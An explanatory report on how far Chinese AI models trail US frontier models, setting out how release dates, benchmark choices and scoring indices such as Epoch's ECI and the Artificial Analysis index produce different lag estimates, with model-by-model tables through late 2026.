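# How long Chinese AI labs took to match US advances, capability by capability

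## What counts as a match, and how a lag is counted

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, and the American companies have usually reached each new level of capability first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 every model at the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) came from the United States. Chinese companies later produced comparable models, and published estimates of the delay range from about a month to more than a year. Some of that variation exists because the delay differs between capabilities. But estimates for the same model can also differ by a factor of four, because people count from different dates and use different tests.

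### The labs

Five American labs account for most of the US releases that others try to match. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Anthropic makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI arm, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, made the Llama models before its current Muse line. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok.

The Chinese field is more crowded. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of companies with competitive models and traces DeepSeek to a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi, and MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, makes language and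 video models. The rest are large internet companies with AI divisions. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen, and Tencent, the company behind WeChat, makes Hunyuan. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the video generator Seedance, and Kuaishou, a short-video platform, makes the video generator Kling.

A match is the first Chinese release, from any company, that equals a named US release on a stated test or function. Because a dozen companies are trying, the national lag is usually shorter than the lag of any single Chinese lab picked in advance. Gul doubts that one Chinese company will ever beat the American leaders on every measure, and expects different companies to pull ahead in different capabilities, as ByteDance did in video. This is a good reason to measure the lag separately for each capability.

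### How labs build, test and distribute a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Labs set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the lab runs an enormous quantity of text, and often images and other data, through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Broad knowledge and fluency come mostly from this stage. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training process shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. This method works best where a computer can do the checking, as in mathematics and programming.

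A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers can train towards public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, because the questions circulate online. Held-out benchmarks avoid this because their questions are unpublished.

People use a finished model in two main ways. An API lets a customer's program send requests to a model on the developer's servers, so the customer never holds the model's parameters, or weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud APIs, then downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek weights and ran them on its own machines.

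Open-weight models usually come without their training data. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found no full data recipe in any of the 16 notable open releases it counted, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Not everyone who downloads a model can run it, either. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla lists for serving it uses 64 or more specialised chips.

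Most leading Chinese models have had open weights while the American frontier has stayed closed, so commentators often quote the gap between open and closed models as if it were the gap between China and the United States. The two gaps have been similar in size, but they measure different things. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes Alibaba's Qwen 4 as closed and available only by API, so it would count in measuring China's lag behind the United States but not in measuring open models' lag behind closed ones.

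### The dates one model can have

"When did it come out?" has up to five answers for a single model.

The earliest date is when the lab has a working version internally, which outsiders rarely learn. Claude Mythos Preview is an exception. Anthropic staff had access from 24 February 2026, according to company documentation cited in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It is unclear whether that was the same version that Anthropic launched on 7 April.

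The next stage is a demonstration, in which the developer shows outputs or test scores but doesn't give the public access. The developer may then offer a limited preview to selected users, as with the April launch of Mythos Preview. Public access follows, when anyone can sign up or pay. The last stage is the publication of weights or a technical paper, which lets other labs inspect the work as well as use it. The order varies, as a paper can precede the product by months, and many models are never released with open weights.

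These dates can be far apart. OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI's table of models lists both dates. A Chinese model that equalled o3 in June 2025 would have been almost six months behind counting from the December date, or about two months behind counting from the April date. The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the weights for 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is CAISI's British counterpart.) *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking abilities. Such delays can also postpone independent tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI as planning to include Kimi K3 in its standard comparison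 of open and closed models only once the weights were out.

Public access can also stop after a launch. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in early June 2026. On 12 June the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everybody, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that the US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The launch is the better date to count from, because the public and every rival could try the model then. Counting from the end of the ban would make any later Chinese match look three weeks faster.

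Release dates can also simply be wrong. One row of Epoch AI's table dates an updated version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 to September 2024, ten months before the original K2 came out, while another row gives September 2025. An error like this would turn a lag into a lead, so the developer's own announcement is the safest source for a date.

### Three lags

Comparing demonstrations with demonstrations and public releases with public releases avoids most of these problems. The three lags below are given in months.

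- The demonstration lag runs from the first US showing of a capability to the first comparable Chinese showing.
- The access lag runs from the date the public could use the US system to the date it could use a comparable Chinese one. It is negative if the Chinese system opened first.
- The score lag runs from a US model's release to the release of the first Chinese model that equals it in independent testing.

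In a hypothetical case, a US lab demonstrates a new kind of system in January and opens it to the public in October. A Chinese lab demonstrates a comparable system in April and opens it to the public in June.

| | US lab | Chinese lab | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | January | April | +3 months |
| Public access | October | June | −4 months |

Both numbers are correct. The Chinese lab demonstrated the capability three months after the US lab and made it available four months before. Mixing the rows is misleading. Chinese access came five months after the US demonstration, and the Chinese demonstration came six months before US access, so someone could use the same four dates to report a Chinese lag of five months or a Chinese lead of six.

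Now suppose independent testers find the Chinese system clearly weaker than the US one, and the first Chinese model to equal the US system arrives the following February. The score lag is then +4 months, counted from the US release in October. The access lag is still −4 months, because people could use a Chinese system of that kind in June.

Demonstrations are the weakest evidence of quality, because the developer picks the examples, and a polished clip or a chart of scores may hide a system that fails most of the time. But demonstrations are good evidence of when outsiders learned that something was possible, which is often when rivals start work. Access dates are firmer, but deciding what counts as "comparable" takes judgement, because two products can offer the same function at very different quality.

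The score lag is meant to compare quality, and it depends on who does the testing. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The results differ largely because the tests differ. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of expert-written science questions, CAISI measured 90% for DeepSeek V4 and 91% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

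CAISI is a US government agency with an interest in how Chinese models compare, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. But CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it had results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score, which makes a setup error unlikely. Hindustan Times describes a separate analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that found much the same pattern, with Chinese models trailing by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. A developer's own scores are therefore a poor basis for measuring a score lag.

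A score lag means little unless the test is named, because even good testing can give one model several lags. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on hacking tasks. Its lag was therefore about six months overall and about four months on hacking tasks.

### Looking backward and looking forward

A score lag compares one US model with the Chinese model that equals it. People who ask "how far behind is China?" usually want a figure for today's best models, which can be given in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the US frontier was at the level of today's best Chinese model. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese labs will take to reach today's US frontier. scaling01 points out that people normally mean the backward-looking gap. It relies on existing scores, while the forward-looking gap is a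 forecast until Chinese labs reach that level.

If both countries improve at the same steady pace, the two gaps are equal. Otherwise they come apart. Write *d* for the distance in points on some capability scale, *u* for the number of points the US frontier has been gaining per month, and *c* for the number Chinese labs will gain per month. Then, roughly:

backward-looking gap = *d* / *u*

forward-looking gap = *d* / *c*

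Suppose Chinese labs are 10 points behind, the US frontier has been gaining 20 points a year, and Chinese labs gain 12. The backward-looking gap is six months, because the US frontier was at the current Chinese level six months ago. The forward-looking gap is ten months, the time Chinese labs need to reach the current US level. If the US frontier then jumps 5 points in a month when no Chinese lab releases anything, the backward-looking gap grows by one month, to seven, because only one more month has passed. The forward-looking gap grows by five months, to fifteen. The backward-looking gap, which is the usual measure, therefore changes little when the leader speeds up.

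For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months by placing it between two US models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks. The same analysis projected that Chinese labs would reach the level of Mythos Preview 8.6 months after its April launch on Moonshot's own trend, or 11 months after on the trend for all Chinese labs. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement in July, the longer projection leaves a little under eight months to go. These figures are uncertain because Kimi K3's score was preliminary, Mythos Preview's score was converted from Anthropic's own version of the index, and the projections assume that the trends continue. Still, the backward-looking and projected lags differ enough that readers need to know which one a figure represents.

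People with a stake in the outcome also make predictions. After the release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, replied that it would not take that long.

Gaps are also hard to measure because models are released at intervals. A Chinese model seldom matches an earlier US model's score exactly, so an analyst has to use the nearest US model below it, the nearest above, or a point on a fitted curve. scaling01's range of 4.4 to 5.3 months comes from using both neighbours. Epoch AI recalculates the gap every day by taking the best Chinese score so far and counting the time since the leading US model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. On this method, the gap grows by a day for each day without a better Chinese model and drops when one appears, so it is narrowest just after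 a big Chinese release. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September because newer models had overtaken it, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### Why a release lag is not a knowledge lag

All of these measures compare things that outsiders can see. What a lab knows how to build is a different matter, and each lab waits for some time between getting a capability to work and letting the public use it. The relation is simple bookkeeping:

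access lag = knowledge lag + (Chinese waiting time − US waiting time)

If the US lab in the invented case had its system working in the November before the January demonstration, and the Chinese lab had its own working in March, the knowledge lag is +4 months. If the US lab then waited eleven months to open its system to the public and the Chinese lab waited three, the access lag is 4 + (3 − 11) = −4 months, meaning the Chinese product reached the public four months earlier even though the Chinese lab worked out the method later.

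How long a lab waits to release a model varies for reasons that have little to do with skill. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing by US labs could add a month to the true gap, and suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models in mid-2026 because the legal position on releasing them was uncertain. If this inference is right, release dates made the Chinese labs look closer than they were. A chip shortage has the opposite effect. Zhipu reportedly pushed back its release calendar in late 2026 because it had less access to advanced processors, according to Tom's Hardware. Such a lab may understand a method but lack the machines to train or serve the model, so its release lag can overstate how far behind its researchers are.

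After a demonstration, every rival knows that the capability is possible, which helps them a good deal in deciding where to focus, but they may still not know how it was done. A lab can also match a product without learning the original method, either by finding a different one or by training on the stronger model's outputs (distillation).

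## How far apart the two frontiers are overall

Across all capabilities, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was about five months behind on Epoch's scale but only about six weeks behind on another popular index. The figures differ because the two indexes combine many test results into one number in different ways.

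### From many tests to one score

Averaging each model's test percentages can mislead because models often have scores on different tests, and a percentage point means more at some scores than at others. Going from 40% to 50% on a test eliminates one error in six, while going from 89% to 99% eliminates ten in eleven.

Psychologists deal with the same problems in school exams through item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI applies the theory to AI by treating each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

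*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 75% chance is odds of 3. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI stretches the ability scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds:

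odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

On this scale, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek's model by 199 points, which means 10^(199/400), or about 3.1 times the odds of solving any given task. GPT-5.5 leads by 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. How large that lead looks in percentages depends on the task:

| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
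|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 95% | 98% | 99.6% |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but GPT-5.5's lead is 51 percentage points on the hard task and less than five on the easy one. Its lead also varies by test in CAISI's raw results. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, where both models scored 96% or more. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of unpublished abstract puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

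Epoch's index, the ECI, rests on the same theory but adds a slope for each benchmark. As scaling01 explains it, a benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The steeper a test's slope, the better it separates models of similar strength. If the slope is shallow, a small difference in scores could reflect a large difference in capability. CAISI's version uses the same slope for every task and gives each domain (mathematics, software and so on) equal weight. Epoch can also calculate an ECI score for a model that has results for only some of the tests.

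Epoch AI sets the ECI scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch, the record score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At the recent pace, a one-point gain takes a little under a month.

Both methods assume that a single ability explains a model's results on every task. A model that is very good at mathematics but poor at long computer tasks therefore gets a middling score, which doesn't accurately describe its ability at either.

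### The lag on Epoch's index

Epoch found an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag was before a Chinese model matched GPT-4. The newest models in the analysis came out in December 2025, so it excludes the Chinese releases of 2026.

Epoch's later table of scores, with data from 1 September 2026, covers part of that period. The lags below, calculated from its scores and release dates, are how long each major US record-holder since early 2025 went unmatched by a Chinese model. They leave out o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which each raised the record by less than half a point, and the two US record-holders that followed GPT-5.4 Pro. No Chinese model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro or those two successors.

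| US model | Released | ECI | First Chinese model to score as high | Released | Score lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8) | 25 July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
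| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | None by 13 August 2026 | | Over 5.3 |

The lags shorten after the middle of 2025, from eight or nine months to between five and seven. This is weak evidence of a trend, because most of these scores are uncertain by about two points either way, which is nearly two months of progress at the current pace. A small difference in scores can change a lag by months, as the o3 row shows. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 146.1, just under a point below o3. Epoch treats scores that close as equal when it calculates the gap, which would reduce the lag behind o3 from 9.4 months to 6.7.

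### CAISI's series, and whether to trust it

In its first evaluation of a Chinese model, in September 2025, CAISI found that the best US model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest differences in software and hacking. It did not estimate the gap in months. In December, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, against 89.8% for GPT-5, and was slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. It lagged mainly on tasks that require many steps with software tools.

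DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026, and in June GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Comparing these two figures may overstate how quickly the gap narrowed, because DeepSeek V4 Pro probably wasn't the best Chinese model available in April. It scored 149.2 on the ECI, below GLM-5.1 at 150.9 and Kimi K2.6 at 151.0, and Kimi K2.6 was only five to six and a half months behind the US frontier. CAISI's tests also changed. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in five domains but GLM-5.2 in four, dropping the abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek's model had done badly.

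A more basic objection is that the US government is evaluating a rival's models, partly with tests that outsiders can't inspect. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which has been open about the result it prefers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called CAISI's first DeepSeek report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and announced that American AI dominates.

CAISI responds that it fixed its tests in advance and checked its set-up against the vendors' own scores. For GLM-5.2, it made this check on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. These steps can't show that the suite of tests was balanced. CAISI also ran the US models with some safeguards switched off in the capability tests, so they refused fewer tasks than the public versions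 do, which makes the American side look somewhat better.

Epoch's similar results are more reassuring, because Epoch is not part of the government. On the ECI, DeepSeek V4 Pro was at least eight and a half months behind and GLM-5.2 about seven. Even if CAISI's suite is biased against Chinese models, it doesn't show a longer lag than the ECI does.

### Kimi K3 on two indices

Artificial Analysis, an AI research firm, publishes the Intelligence Index, which combines a fixed list of tests using weights the firm chooses. When Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, its score fell between those of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. This gives a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months. scaling01 also fitted a curve through each country's successive best models, which reduces the effect of release timing, and got a gap of 2.9 months.

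On the ECI, Kimi K3 scores between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, which puts the gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Shortly after Kimi K3's launch, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from a handful of benchmarks. Epoch's own score is now 157.3. That is still between the same two models' scores, so the range is unchanged, but it is about midway between them instead of near the lower one, which lowers the central estimate from 5.3 months to 4.9.

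Epoch gives a 90% confidence interval of 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3. On Epoch's trend line for the US frontier, the low end corresponds to a gap of about seven months and the high end to about three. Five months is therefore a reasonable central figure, but the interval is too wide for decimal places to be meaningful.

Three Chinese models released in the spring and summer of 2026 have lags on more than one measure:

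| Chinese model | Artificial Analysis | CAISI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | | About 8 months | 8.5–10.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | About 4 months | About 6 months | 6.9–8.3 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 1.2–1.6 months | | 4.4–5.3 |

The Artificial Analysis figure for GLM-5.2 comes from Hindustan Times, which reported that a comparable Western model had come out in February. For the two models with both an Artificial Analysis figure and an ECI figure, the ECI lag is about three months longer.

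Much of this difference comes from the choice of tests. According to scaling01, tool-use and short coding tasks made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is very good at those. It is weaker at research-level mathematics. In early results on FrontierMath, one of the tests in the ECI, it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. scaling01 prefers the ECI for measuring general capability and treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems fair, although a buyer who wants a coding assistant may care more about the Artificial Analysis index.

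Kimi K3 did even better on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, beating Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twelve of the 35 tested vision and another 12 tested work with tools, but none tested long context or hacking.

Kimi K3 did not lag US models on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. It went straight to the top of the coding leaderboard, the first Chinese model to do so, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that the gap had shrunk from months to something like a few weeks, as reported in Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera*. The Artificial Analysis score supports his conclusion, but the ECI does not.

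The projected gap was longer. scaling01's projections for reaching the level of Mythos Preview were 8.6 months for Moonshot and 11 months for all Chinese labs, with wide 90% ranges of 7.1 to 10.6 months and 8.7 to 14.4 months. Epoch's higher score for Kimi K3 gives no reason to expect an earlier match, because Epoch also raised its score for Fable 5, the publicly released relative of Mythos Preview, from about 160 to 162.5. The distance between Kimi K3 and Fable 5 therefore grew from 4.5 points to 5.2.

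### Why percentages mislead

On 5 October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at 3%, a record low. Seven weeks later, the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese model scored 47, a gap of 28%. These figures do not show that the gap grew ninefold in seven weeks.

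The 3% gap comes from LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. The difference is 2.3 points, or just under 3% of the Anthropic score. The gap is larger when measured by points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, about 14% more than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

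A percentage also can't be read as a length of time. Calculating the lag in months from LiveBench would require knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. If that happened in spring 2026, the lag is about six months, even though the scores are only 2.3 points apart. When the leaders are near the top of a test's scale, scores rise slowly, so a small difference can represent a lot of time.

Most benchmarks eventually reach this state, called saturation, because developers work on whatever the current tests measure until nearly every model does well. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, says many labs buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. Its article *GLM-5.3* treats this as normal across the industry and considers the resulting scores genuine, but expects GLM-5.3 to be a narrower model than its American rivals. A narrowing gap on an old test can therefore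 mean that the follower caught up, that the test ran out of hard questions, or both. Bloomberg Intelligence's series has this weakness. Its gap ran at 10–15% for a year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). The gap probably did narrow, but the speed is hard to interpret. It also varies greatly by task. In the same article, GLM-5.2 scored 81 on command-line tasks against Opus 4.8's 85, but 13 against 26 on long programming projects.

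Index makers respond to saturation by swapping in harder tests, so scores from different versions of an index aren't comparable. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored 60, and GLM-5.2 scored 53, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On version 4.3 of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* lists Opus 5 at 51 and GLM-5.2 at 39. Neither model had changed, but Opus 5's score fell 12 points and GLM-5.2's fell 14, which widened the gap between them from 10 points to 12. Comparing Kimi K3's 60 in August with the 47 of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November would wrongly suggest that Moonshot's models were getting worse.

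A model's ECI score can change because Epoch refits the index as new results come in. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 in Epoch's earlier table and 146.5 in its September 2026 table, a difference equal to a month and a half of US progress.

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, concluded in 2026 that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site, points out that Stanford measured the gap in benchmark percentages, not time. US and Chinese models had traded first place on performance benchmarks several times. That is compatible with a lag of several months on the ECI, where no Chinese model has held first place.

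### Is the gap widening?

The gap between the best US and Chinese ECI scores has widened and narrowed with individual releases, so the apparent trend depends on which dates are compared. The gap was 3.0 points when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 8.6 at the end of that year, and 10.7 at the end of April 2026, after the release of GPT-5.5 Pro. Kimi K3 cut it to 5.2 in July.

Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models trailed closed ones, averaged over every day in a period. This lag is a fair proxy for the gap between Chinese and US labs, although the comparison leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max. The lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

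The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Epoch refitted the ECI many times on resampled test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the refits. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the average is six months. Six months fits better with Epoch's finding that the gap averages 8 ECI points, since the US frontier takes about seven months to gain that much. Epoch says its estimate may still be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs sometimes withhold their best models.

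By contrast, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, concludes that the time open models take to catch up halves from one era to the next. It divides recent history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses a new set of benchmarks for each to avoid saturation. For each era, it measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model. In the reasoning era, an updated version of DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1 after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

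The result rests on only three eras and depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the authors' own tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as the starting model, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. The method also leaves out the later models of each era, such as o3, which led on the ECI for over nine months.

Cloutier and colleagues also give good evidence against the objection that US labs only look slower because they now spend longer on safety testing. GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended, while Fable 5 was released 114 days after Mythos finished training, assuming, as they do, that training ended in mid-February 2026. They concede that benchmarks miss something, because they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite.

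In the most recent overall comparison, from late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. It suggested that the gap might grow to nine months. This forecast assumes that US measures against distillation slow the Chinese labs further, and the article shows no calculation behind it. In September, Mozilla had estimated a gap of three to six months for open-weight models.

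The article also cites an Epoch report as finding a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. But that report, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier only on hacking-related tests, so its result doesn't measure overall capability.

The gap probably widened in the autumn. In July, Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In late November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A new version of the index changed the scale, which affects rankings less than scores, but it also added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. It is not known how many months the gap grew by, because no overall estimate yet compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with earlier American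 models on a common scale.

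## GPT-4 and the claims that China trailed by years

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Chinese developers took about 14 months to match it, the longest lag that Epoch AI has measured. Well-placed people said that China was two or three years behind, both before the match and for a few months after it. Later, some people made the opposite mistake, announcing that China had caught up or moved ahead while American models still led by several months.

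### The match to GPT-4

Epoch AI dates the match to May 2024 without naming the model, but its scores suggest it was DeepSeek-V2, released on 7 May. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.5 on the ECI and GPT-4 scored 125.8, which is a tie by Epoch's own one-point margin, although Epoch describes it as a Chinese model surpassing GPT-4. The first Chinese model to score higher than GPT-4 was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 129.3 and came out in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4.

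Scores from this period are rough. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-4 runs from 118.6 to 130.4. If the low end is right, Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, came within 1.3 points of GPT-4 less than eight months after GPT-4's release. If the high end is right, no Chinese model equalled GPT-4 until DeepSeek-V3 in late December 2024, after 21 months.

Baidu, China's largest search company, unveiled Ernie 4.0 in October 2023 and presented it as GPT-4's equal. Zhipu's GLM-4 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max followed with comparisons to GPT-4. Epoch's table doesn't include any of the three, so there are no ECI scores to check the developers' claims against. If one of these models was as good as GPT-4, the true lag was shorter than 14 months.

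There were reasons to be sceptical of Chinese launches. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an article for the magazine Foreign Affairs, describe two that disappointed. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced its WuDao 2.0 model in 2021 with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor. But WuDao 2.0 combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count, and more parameters don't make a model better unless the data and computing power grow too. Baidu launched its first chatbot, Ernie Bot, using only prerecorded examples, and early users found that it stumbled on basic arithmetic and translation. Few outsiders checked such claims in a systematic way. Five months after the Foreign Affairs article, ChinaTalk's *Putting China’s Top LLMs to the Test* complained of a "glaring lack" of hands-on analysis. ("LLM" stands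 for large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots.)

The access lag for GPT-4 was also about 14 months if DeepSeek-V2 was the first comparable Chinese model. Paying ChatGPT users could try GPT-4 on launch day, and anyone could download DeepSeek-V2. The demonstration lag was seven months if Ernie 4.0 was comparable when Baidu unveiled it, but only Baidu's own claim supports that.

The lag was so long partly because Chinese labs started from a low base. The best Chinese model in Epoch's table scored 111.8 in September 2023 and 117.3 in November, about the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Meanwhile, the US record rose only from GPT-4's 125.8 to 127.2 in April 2024. DeepSeek-V2 reached GPT-4's level 14 months after GPT-4, but only two months after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the first US model with a clearly higher score.

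### A rule for scoring claims

Two gaps calculated from Epoch's scores serve as the test for each claim about how far behind China was.

- **The backward-looking gap on the date of the claim.** This is a range. The longer figure is the age of the newest US record-holder that the best Chinese model had equalled. The shorter figure is the age of the next US record-holder, which was still ahead.
- **The time the match then took.** This is the number of months between the claim and the first Chinese model to come within a point of the US model that led on that date.

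A claim is right if it overlaps with either gap or misses it by less than two months, which is about the uncertainty in most recent scores. It is too long if both gaps were shorter than claimed, and too short if both were longer. If the backward-looking range spans more than a year, the verdict depends on how long the match took. A claim that China is level or ahead is right only if a Chinese model was within a point of the highest score or above it.

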